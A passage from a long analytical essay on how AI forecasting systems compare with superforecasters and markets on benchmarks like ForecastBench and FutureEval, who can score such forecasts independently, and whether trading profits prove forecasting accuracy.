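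Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and had many questions to answer in little time. About eight of them answered each question, but the company says even its basic service uses at least 16. Those 16 or more discuss the question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters did better than individuals.

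This objection seems partly right. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which captures some of the benefit of working as a group. The AI systems also forecast each market question only once, so neither side could revise. But a time limit hurts people much more than machines, since a program can research 500 questions in a day and a person can't. The 2024 score is probably a fair estimate of what a few superforecasters can do quickly on a long list of questions, but it probably underestimates what a full team can do in two weeks on one question that matters to a client.

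The questions may also favor AI. Developers now know which data sources and templates ForecastBench uses, so they can build a separate statistical model for each one, which the superforecasters had no chance to do. This isn't cheating, because knowing that a question will concern the inflation rate doesn't reveal next year's inflation, but it rewards a narrower skill than forecasting in general. Some market questions are similar. Good Judgment's examples are whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment would prefer questions from people who have to make decisions, which are also the questions its clients pay for.

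The institute planned to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026, along with its new superforecaster round. In October Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering the human forecasts. Alexander's November claim of parity still relied on the July results. No results from the new round seem to have appeared by early December.

The new round will let both sides answer the same questions on the same day, so there will be no need to extrapolate from 2024. But it may not produce a clear winner. If the superforecasters answer 250 market questions, and their forecasts typically differ from an AI system's by 10 percentage points, the test can reliably detect only differences in score of about 0.016 or more, which is as much as AI improved in a year. Results will also come slowly, since only 57 of the 90 market questions from 2024 had resolved after two years.

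### How much of the score is the market price?

ForecastBench's organizers supply the market price with each market question, and everyone on the main leaderboard may use it. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues noticed that some models were copying it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, the top AI system at the time, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its rank was therefore little evidence of its own ability to forecast.

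Dominus worked out what a forecaster could score in August 2026 by copying. The price that the organizers supply is about ten days old by the deadline, so there are two prices to copy:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Someone who copies the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
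| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better if they had just copied the price. Without the price, they did hardly better than always saying 50%. This is a harsh test of what AI can do, because the models used a simple prompt and could not search the news. Still, the result shows how misleading the score of 68.1 would be on its own.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than any copier, so at least in this sample their forecasts added something beyond the market price. Both also used the price. Cassi's system first makes its own forecast, and if this differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In an earlier version, this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. One superforecaster explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

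Copying doesn't explain why Cassi's system matched the superforecasters, since both had the same help. But a company that wants to know whether its main supplier will go bankrupt usually has no market price to start from. ForecastBench shows that the best systems can slightly improve on a price, which is weak evidence of how they would do without one.

After the correction that left no entry demonstrably ahead of the market, 442 of Dominus's 527 entries were significantly behind it, compared with 437 before the correction. The correction limits false alarms to 5% of all findings and can allow a looser threshold when most entries really are worse. He describes this as a comparison with the price supplied to the entries. However, the scores he tested subtract the price on the day of the deadline, which was more accurate than the supplied price by 0.0076 on average. A system that copied the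 supplied price exactly would therefore lose by about 0.0076 and, if it answered enough questions, would be counted among the 442.

Dominus's other comparison uses the supplied price and gives a milder result. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than someone who copied that price. This is a simple count, without a significance test. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the supplied price is typically ten days old and that ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's Brier score, but the counts are Dominus's own. Both comparisons support his main point that most entries would have done at least as well by copying the market price.

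Beating the market is also difficult because many of the questions are nearly settled. On half of them, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance and the price is 3%, even the best possible forecaster can't improve on it.

### Professionals against bots

In FutureEval, professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, so the bots aren't compared with an old human score. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them as they could copy a shared price. A bot can still look for prices on another site if it has a similar question.

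In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It combined the team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and did the same with the professionals' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. If the bots gave 80% to the outcome and the professionals gave 90%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −11.8. Zero means that the teams did equally well. The results up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus and the summer score from Wilson:

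| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last margin, calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, suggests that the summer result was less precise than the spring one, although it was closer to zero.

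The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck, since the margins of error don't come close to overlapping. The spring margin is also much narrower, although the number of shared questions was almost the same (99 and 93). The standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18, so the two teams must have disagreed much less on a typical question. Better bots would produce this pattern, but so would easier questions, on which everyone gives similar answers.

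The late 2024 result illustrates why "no significant difference" should not count as equality. The bots trailed the professionals by 8.9 points, but the margin of error just included zero, so a developer using that standard could have announced that AI had caught up. In the next two seasons, the bots lost by 17.7 and 20 points.

Metaculus says its spring result "should not be confused with a tie". To show that two teams are practically equal, an organizer has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole margin of error falls within that limit. If Metaculus had announced that it would ignore differences of up to five points, roughly the difference between giving the outcome 76% and 80%, the spring result would have shown practical equality, because its margin runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer result would not have met that limit, and neither result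 would have met a limit of three points. Nobody set a limit in advance, and choosing one now would let either side get the answer it wanted.

The spring result also depends on the measure. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would happen only about one time in a hundred. But when the bots won, they won by larger margins, so the average came out nearly even. A team can win more questions without being more skilled. If a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening, a team that says 95% will beat a team that says 90% on nine questions out of ten, but get a worse average because of the tenth. Metaculus chose its method at the start of the series and made only small changes later, so it wasn't free to pick whichever result it preferred.

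Results also differed by question type. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but they led by 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. If the pattern is real, a tournament with only yes-or-no questions, like ForecastBench, would leave out the type of question on which the bots do best.

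### One bot or ten?

The FutureEval score is for a team of ten bots from different developers, but a customer buys only one system. In spring 2026 the highest-ranked bot scored −4.51 by itself against the professionals' team, worse than the bot team's −1.25. Metaculus also ranked the bots and professionals individually on the 99 shared questions, and nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. According to Wilson, only four professionals finished above every bot by the summer, though professionals still took six of the first ten places.

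Adding more bots to a team does not always improve its score. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots pulled the team's median away from the good forecasts.

Cassi's system led ForecastBench in July and was level with the superforecasters, but in FutureEval's spring tournament its bot came 14th in the individual ranking, below all ten professionals. The two results are compatible, since the bot's average of 17.43 has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way, and the version that led ForecastBench dates from May, after the tournament's questions had closed. Still, a company in Cassi's position could truthfully advertise that it had matched superforecasters without mentioning that ten professionals had finished ahead of it. A developer could also quote the bot team's −0.26 as evidence for its own product, although that score includes the work of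 nine competitors.

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions per season, such as who would win the Nepali elections. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, which Astral Codex Ten called a statistical dead heat. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he calls such tournaments closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head tests.

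His caution seems right, because fifty questions are few and Aldous's simulations show that the winner of a large contest is often not the best forecaster. The cup is better evidence that several bots are among the strongest entrants than that any particular bot is better than any particular person. Still, he had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and the cup helped change his mind. The next result will come from the autumn cup, which ends on January 1, 2027.

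### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper ran a backtest that started with the November 2024 decision and took precautions against leaked information. The AI system did about as well as the market. Harford, who writes for the Financial Times, also says that AI is neither better nor worse than the market on interest rates.

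The system's explanations suggest why it did so. Before the April 2026 decision, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and it had also used them before the September 2025 decision. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong.

Superforecasters have done better on these questions in the past. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarizes an earlier Financial Times analysis, which found them 30% more accurate on average than the futures market in 2024–2025. A newspaper did the scoring, so this is better evidence than a company's own figures, although Good Judgment naturally publicizes favorable articles.

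The sample is small, however. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the AI system's test can have covered little more than a dozen, and market prices usually give a good indication of the outcome in advance. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, the market price was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast dropped below 90% before coming back up. The Fed did cut rates. If the market price was 92%, its squared error was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. Without a cut, the superforecasters' error would have been 1 and the market's 0.846. One such miss would have cancelled the superforecasters' advantage over the market from 24 correct forecasts like this one. A dozen or so decisions are too few to tell whether the superforecasters were right to be certain or have so far been lucky.

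Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI system tied to market trackers can never avoid following the market when it overreacts, because the system's forecasts move with the market. Its example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and traders suddenly expected the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. This may be true of the system that the Financial Times tested, but it doesn't apply to every AI forecaster. Cassi's system also uses market prices, and on ForecastBench's questions it seems to have improved on them by about as much as the superforecasters did.

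### Questions that these tests leave out

None of these tests show how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Answers to such questions are often more useful to someone making a decision than a plain forecast. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is working on a new test.

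Conditional forecasts are hard for an outsider to score, because if the Democrats lose, nobody learns what would have happened had they won. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with the computer game *Freeciv*, in which players build a civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times to see how much that decision mattered. But a system could be good at predicting a game with fixed rules and still be poor at predicting an economy, so somebody will have to check whether the results also apply outside the game.

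Matching superforecasters also doesn't make a system accurate on subjects that superforecasters find difficult. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A test that compares AI only with superforecasters would miss an error that both make. ForecastBench and FutureEval would record the error because they score every forecast against what happened, but readers wouldn't learn of it from a headline about who is ahead.

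## When is an outside scorer independent?

Almost everyone who scores AI forecasts, or disputes the scores, has something to gain from the result. Metaculus writes and resolves the questions for its bot tournaments and also enters its own bots. According to Metaculus, donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help pay for the language models that entrants use. The three donors are competitors, so none would tolerate a favor to another, but all would probably like AI to beat the human professionals. There is no sign that this has influenced the scores. Metaculus published the bots' heavy defeats in 2025 and still had the donations in 2026.

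The donations could more easily affect which company's models do well. Hobbyists tend to use whichever models are free, so a generous donor gets more bots built on its models and more chances to finish near the top. The free OpenAI credits have run out faster than the others, and the highest-placed bot makers in Metaculus's survey had all used OpenAI's models, though these bot makers may have just preferred them.

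The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, depends heavily on one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records grants of $10.08 million over three years, awarded in February 2025. The foundation had earlier given the institute $6.3 million. It also gave $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts and $100,000 for work on a forecasting benchmark for language models. The benchmark grant was part of the foundation's work on the risks of advanced AI, and a funder with that concern might find evidence of rapid AI progress useful. But the institute's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, made superforecasters famous through his research and might not want a machine to beat them.

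ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops AI models and also led a live forecasting benchmark with researchers from Fudan, Stanford and Princeton. The benchmark's software collects questions from 195 websites, stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes and computes the scores (*FutureX*, 2025). ByteDance's competitors therefore rely on ByteDance for nearly every step of the evaluation.

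The critics have interests too, since Good Judgment sells human forecasts and FutureSearch sells AI ones.

### Checking an interested party

A critic's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. FutureSearch began its criticism of the four claims from 2024 by disclosing that cheap superhuman bots would "obsolete a lot of our work". It later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the criticized work look worse. It had written that the Center for AI Safety compared its bot with an average of five random forecasts, when the comparison was with the Metaculus crowd, and that the combined AI forecast in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* used no information from the internet, although three of the 12 models could search. But FutureSearch's main objection to *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, that its standard for equality is loose, is correct,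 and anyone can confirm it with a subtraction.

Good Judgment made a similarly checkable complaint in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed several groups about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Its blog post called the superforecasters "the most bullish group" because their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment had a commercial reason to look for omissions, but *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a passage that is in the full report but not in the post, in which some forecasters warned that the old human baseline and the many data-heavy questions might exaggerate AI's ability.

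The same article says that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on market questions. The superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI system scored 0.59, where lower is better. It would be equally accurate to say that the superforecasters' score was about a third lower, but Good Judgment used the more impressive description.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosing financial interests and keeping people who have them out of the decision, but adds that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Shared funding is also easy to overlook. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch* lists a $356,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to FutureSearch in May 2025, for research on automatic question writing. The same foundation therefore supports both the organizer of a leading benchmark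 and a company that develops AI forecasters. Agreement between the two would be slightly weaker evidence than if they had separate funders.

One way to judge a scorer's independence is to ask what it would lose by publishing a bad result. A firm that Larkfield has hired might lose next year's contract.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees,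 so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
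2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

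Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that were under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of the plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

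The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particulate matter, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from honest auditors being more willing to work under those rules.

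Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since a few very dirty plants under the old rules contributed a lot to it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

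Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the result may not apply elsewhere, and that over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay alone, an auditor could keep the extra money and still write a false report. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose whom to rehire. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

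Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But all of these plants got the bonuses at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed.

### Could the same rules work for AI forecasts?

All four changes have fairly simple equivalents in forecast scoring. Larkfield and other developers could each pay a flat fee into a pool. The pool's manager would draw a scorer at random from a list. A second scorer would recheck some of the outcomes, and the first would earn a bonus for getting them right.

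Rechecking 20% of 400 questions would take the second scorer about 17 hours at 13 minutes per question, the time FutureSearch's expert spent. But a random 20% may not be enough. If the first scorer had wrongly decided four outcomes in Larkfield's favor, the sample would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of including at least one of them. Four such errors on forecasts of 95% would improve Larkfield's Brier score by 0.009, more than many of the leads that developers advertise. The second scorer should therefore also recheck every question on which the system was very confident and the evidence was unclear.

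Scores would be easier to recheck than emissions in Gujarat, which could change between two honest readings. Getting developers to participate would be harder. The Gujarat plants had a legal duty to file an audit, and the regulator could cut off their electricity, yet roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year. No law requires an AI developer to have its accuracy claims checked, so a developer that expected a bad score could decline to take part. Random assignment would probably attract only developers confident of a good score, unless customers began to insist on it.

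Forecasting researchers could, however, find out which of the changes matters, because hundreds of people can resolve the same ambiguous question, whereas a plant has only one auditor at a time. An experiment could give them all the same disputed questions, tell one group that the developer will decide whether to rehire them and another that someone will recheck their answers, and compare the groups' mistakes. The stakes would be lower than in a real contract, so the experiment might understate the effect of wanting to be rehired.

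### A change in who pays

Credit ratings are a simpler test because mainly the payer changed. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In 1970, the agency Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds. Investors paid its rival S&P until July 1974, when S&P began charging the companies too.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to the same level, an average increase of about a fifth of a rating category. The increase occurred only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if payment was the cause.

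The study shows that S&P became more generous, but not that its earlier ratings were more accurate. Investors may have been paying for ratings that were too harsh. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. A scorer with a conflict of interest can therefore be more accurate than a less competent scorer without one.

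### When the buyer keeps score

In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, invited research teams to try to forecast world events better than a simple average of many people's opinions. IARPA, which was buying the forecasts, controlled most of the scoring in the tournament that followed from 2011 to 2015.

Under the rules in IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), teams could suggest questions and the sources that would settle them, but IARPA's program manager chose the questions and gave every team the same ones. The government also recruited a separate group of forecasters, whose simple average served as the baseline. Teams were supposed to beat it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third, and IARPA could stop funding those that fell behind. The five teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day,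 according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. As a result, a team could not quietly drop a question it was doing badly on or improve an old forecast.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, from which the company Good Judgment later grew. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, who led the team, report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that it beat a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, on more than 200 questions. The government's case study puts its lead over the benchmark at about 70%. The team's own figure of 60% is lower, though the two may refer to different periods or control groups. Tetlock and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest, even though they were describing their own victory. This may have met the journal's rules, but it shows that readers can't rely on such declarations to list every interest.

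A buyer has a good reason to score honestly. IARPA wanted to use the best forecasting method with its own analysts, and a flattering score could have led it to choose a worse method. Buyers also know which questions they need answered. But they are not completely neutral, since a program manager would like the program to look successful. IARPA also kept the questions and forecasts behind a password during the tournament, so the public had to trust its scores.

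Such a tournament is hard to run with people. Four of the five teams had trouble finding and keeping enough forecasters, who each had to spend about an hour a week on the work. Using AI systems as forecasters would remove that problem, but someone would still have to write and resolve the questions. For a later tournament that combined people and machines, IARPA lists MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, as its partner for testing and evaluation.

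### When other scientists keep score

Biologists had a similar problem when some developers made overoptimistic claims about programs that predict the shapes of proteins. In 1994 they began CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein shapes that laboratories have not yet made public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results and publish their findings in a scientific journal. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who help organize the contest, call blind testing and independent assessment its core components.

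CASP also lets groups ask for anonymity, but the organizers name the top performers anyway. If a group publishes an account of its own performance, the organizers may release its official results so that readers can compare the two. A similar rule on ForecastBench would stop a company from advertising one good result while hiding its other entries, but a company that performed badly and kept quiet could remain anonymous.

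Assessors from the same field understand the subject and don't depend on the entrants for their pay. They may still know the entrants personally or hope to work with them. A contest held every two years would also be too slow for AI forecasters.

### Comparing the candidates

A paid contractor is usually the easiest outside scorer to arrange. For safety audits of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors' pay not depend on the result and that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators should have full control over what they publish. These rules would help, but a contractor with a fixed fee can still hope for another contract. Changing contractors regularly would reduce that hope. In safety audits this takes a lot of work because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, but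 a forecast scorer needs to understand only the questions.

A developer's rival will look for faults without being paid, and it knows where to look. But if it computed the final score, it would have as much reason to be harsh as the developer has to be generous, as Oostrom's drug trials also suggest. It is safer to let the rival raise objections and have somebody else rule on them.

An academic organizer that takes no money from developers may still need their cooperation, because a benchmark attracts little attention if the best systems aren't entered. Safety testers depend on developers even more. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access. An organizer of forecasting tests is less dependent, because it can score a system's forecasts without access to the system.

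These differences suggest different people for different jobs:

| Job | Good choice | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | A buyer who needs the answers | The developer or a rival, who each know which subjects suit their own system |
| Choosing which questions count | An academic organizer who draws them at random | Anyone who has seen how the forecasts turned out |
| Recording the forecasts | A contractor with a server that the developer can't edit | The developer |
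| Resolving | Experts without an entry in the test, or a contractor whose work someone rechecks | The developer, a rival, or a contractor who hopes to be rehired |
| Computing the score | Anyone, including the developer, if outsiders can repeat the calculation | Anyone who keeps the data private |
| Publishing | A buyer or organizer who has promised a date | A contractor whose client can veto the report |
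| Paying | A common pool, a foundation or the buyer | The developer, if it also picks the scorer |

### The developer's case for scoring itself

Developers have good reasons to do some of the scoring themselves, most importantly speed. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) says that live benchmarks make developers wait days or weeks for each result. FutureX, for example, takes about two weeks.

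Metaculus has made outside scoring faster with MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments in which software writes and resolves about 60 questions each. By the earlier formula for sample sizes, 60 questions are enough to detect a difference in Brier score of about 0.05, but most improvements to a good system are much smaller. Developers will therefore keep using their own tests to choose between versions, and customers have little reason to object unless the developer also advertises those scores.

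Self-scoring is also cheaper, because the developer already has the staff and the software. An outside test can cost entrants little if somebody else pays. Metaculus can offer entrants free use of language models because AI companies donate it. Refusing the donations would remove a conflict of interest, but it might also drive away many of the hobbyists who build some of the best bots.

In forecasting, a developer can run its own system and send the outside scorer only the probabilities. This answers another objection developers can raise, that outsiders may not know how to run their systems properly, which may have been a real problem with o3. The developers of one forecasting system did this with FutureX for three weeks in September 2026, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). However, they still decided how to present the results, and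 their main comparison used only the two levels of multiple-choice questions, leaving out the two levels of open-ended ones, because their work concerned probabilities. That is a sensible reason, and they also published the full results.

Outside scoring is harder to arrange when forecasts must stay secret. An investment firm such as Bridgewater could lose money if its forecasts reached other traders before it had acted on them. It could instead send an outside scorer forecasts on subjects it doesn't trade in, but a good score on elections would be only weak evidence that it can predict interest rates.

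## Can trading profits replace a scorer?

A firm that wants to keep its forecasts secret could offer its trading profits as evidence that they are accurate. A trader who buys bets when the price is too low and sells when it is too high makes money on average, so if a system keeps beating the market, nobody would seem to need to score its forecasts. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if AI forecasters disagree, the one to trust is the one that wins money from the others on prediction markets.

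There are good reasons to use trading profits instead of a scorer. On an exchange such as Kalshi, the developer doesn't write the questions, decide the outcomes or calculate the account balance, and the exchange records every trade. But the developer still chooses which accounts to talk about, and when.

Alexander's July 2026 post reports two such claims. The founder of the start-up Preseen told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, an average of nearly fivefold growth each month. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims, but his post includes no account records for the Kalshi profits, and no outside confirmation seems to have appeared since.

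FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes a paper portfolio, in which the company recorded imaginary trades at real prices and so made no real profits. On August 5, 2025, its system forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 share index. The company then recorded bets on the shares that looked most undervalued and against those that looked most overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio had an annualized return of 21% beyond what the market's movements explained.

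### How likely is a lucky $2 million?

If every bet on Kalshi is fairly priced and a trader has no special knowledge, her $35 will on average still be $35 at the end, however she bets. If she stops as soon as she reaches $2 million, her average final wealth is at least $2 million times her chance of getting there, because she can't end with less than nothing. That average is $35, so her chance is at most 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. In general, the chance of ever multiplying a stake by *M* through fair bets is at most 1/*M*.

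This result is a form of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It holds even if the trader checks her balance every minute and stops on her best day, because the calculation assumes that she stops at the best moment. With ordinary significance tests, repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

The statistician Glenn Shafer has proposed the same idea as a general method, which he calls testing by betting. To test whether someone's probabilities are right, a tester bets against them at the odds they imply. The factor by which the tester's money grows measures the evidence against the probabilities. Multiplying the stake by 20 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms.

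Fees make the bound stricter, since a trader without an edge then loses money on average. If Preseen's $2 million came from a single deposit of $35 in its only account, luck is a very poor explanation. Making that much by luck would be like betting everything on a coin toss and winning about 16 times in a row.

### Every deposit and every account

The bound applies only to a complete record. If the founder began with $35 but later added $20,000, the money grew about a hundredfold, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 57,000. The bound is also weaker if the record leaves out an account that lost everything.

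The bound also doesn't apply to an account picked from many because it did well. Imagine 1,000 traders without any skill who each start with $1 and bet all their money on each of seven coin tosses. On average, about eight of them (1,000/2⁷) win all seven and end up with $128 each. Each winner had less than a 1% chance of doing so, but the group still has about $1,000 in total, as much as it started with.

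Similarly, if a million gamblers each started with $35, we could expect up to about 17 to reach $2 million by luck. A blogger at a prediction market conference is much more likely to meet one of these winners than someone who lost $35.

Preseen has shown some forecasting skill outside Kalshi, though. Two of its bots did well in Metaculus's spring tournament, and Alexander reports that one beat all the humans in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. Another had fallen to 40th place in the summer cup when he wrote. These results make it plausible that Preseen had a real advantage on Kalshi, but they can't confirm the $2 million.

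The bound is almost useless for judging FutureSearch's stock portfolio. The portfolio gained at an annual rate of 21%, or about 15% over nine months, and a trader without an edge could have up to an 87% chance (1/1.15) of being that far ahead at some point. A better measure is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which divides the average annual return, less a benchmark, by how much returns vary. FutureSearch reports a ratio of 3.1, which over nine months puts its average return about 2.7 standard errors above the benchmark (3.1 × √0.75). That would happen by luck about once in 270 tries.

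That is fairly strong evidence if this was the only portfolio and FutureSearch had fixed the end date in advance. About four in 1,000 unskilled portfolios would do as well. The company's positions may also have been less independent than they look, since shares that seem undervalued for similar reasons can rise together. FutureSearch's tournament results are easier to trust because other organizations computed the rankings. FutureSearch lists its bot as second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament and its best entry as 19th of 506 on ForecastBench.

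### Profit without accuracy, and accuracy without profit

To make money, a forecaster only has to be on the right side of the price. Suppose an event has a 65% chance, the market price implies 60%, and a system forecasts 90%. The system spends 60 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and earns 5 cents on average. But its expected Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the market's 0.23 and the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. This profitable system would badly mislead a customer who relied on its 90% forecast.

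An excellent forecaster can also earn nothing, because profit depends on other people's mistakes. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a reply to Alexander's post, describes a study of American football, baseball and film revenues in which prediction markets did only slightly better than polls and simple statistical models. The reply concludes that most such events are too chaotic for anyone to forecast much better. If that is right, even a perfect system would find few badly priced bets on these events.

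Thin markets limit profits further. In February 2026, FutureSearch built a second paper portfolio, on Kalshi, to test whether its forecasts were better than the market's. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, the company's report on the test, promised a result with "no ambiguity, no hand-waving". FutureSearch forecast 153 markets, found 24 bets worth making and tried to invest $100,000. It could invest only about half of the money at acceptable prices, and only eight of the 24 bets filled completely. The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The system forecast a 45% chance, while the market price implied 6%. If the system was right, this was its best forecast, but it would have earned very little because only $60 worth of contracts was available.

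Four of the bets, with nearly a third of the invested money, also depended on the same event. They would gain if Jasmine Crockett beat James Talarico in the Democratic primary for a Texas Senate seat. FutureSearch hoped for a clear answer within a month or two, but even 24 independent bets would probably have been too few to give one. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting the advantage would take about 155 bets if each price was near 50% and wrong by 10 points.

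Two more of the bets, worth $7,315, were that Ali Khamenei would remain Iran's supreme leader. He died two days later. Kalshi settled a similar contract at the last price before his death. If it settled these bets the same way, the loss depended on how the price had moved as well as on what happened to Khamenei.

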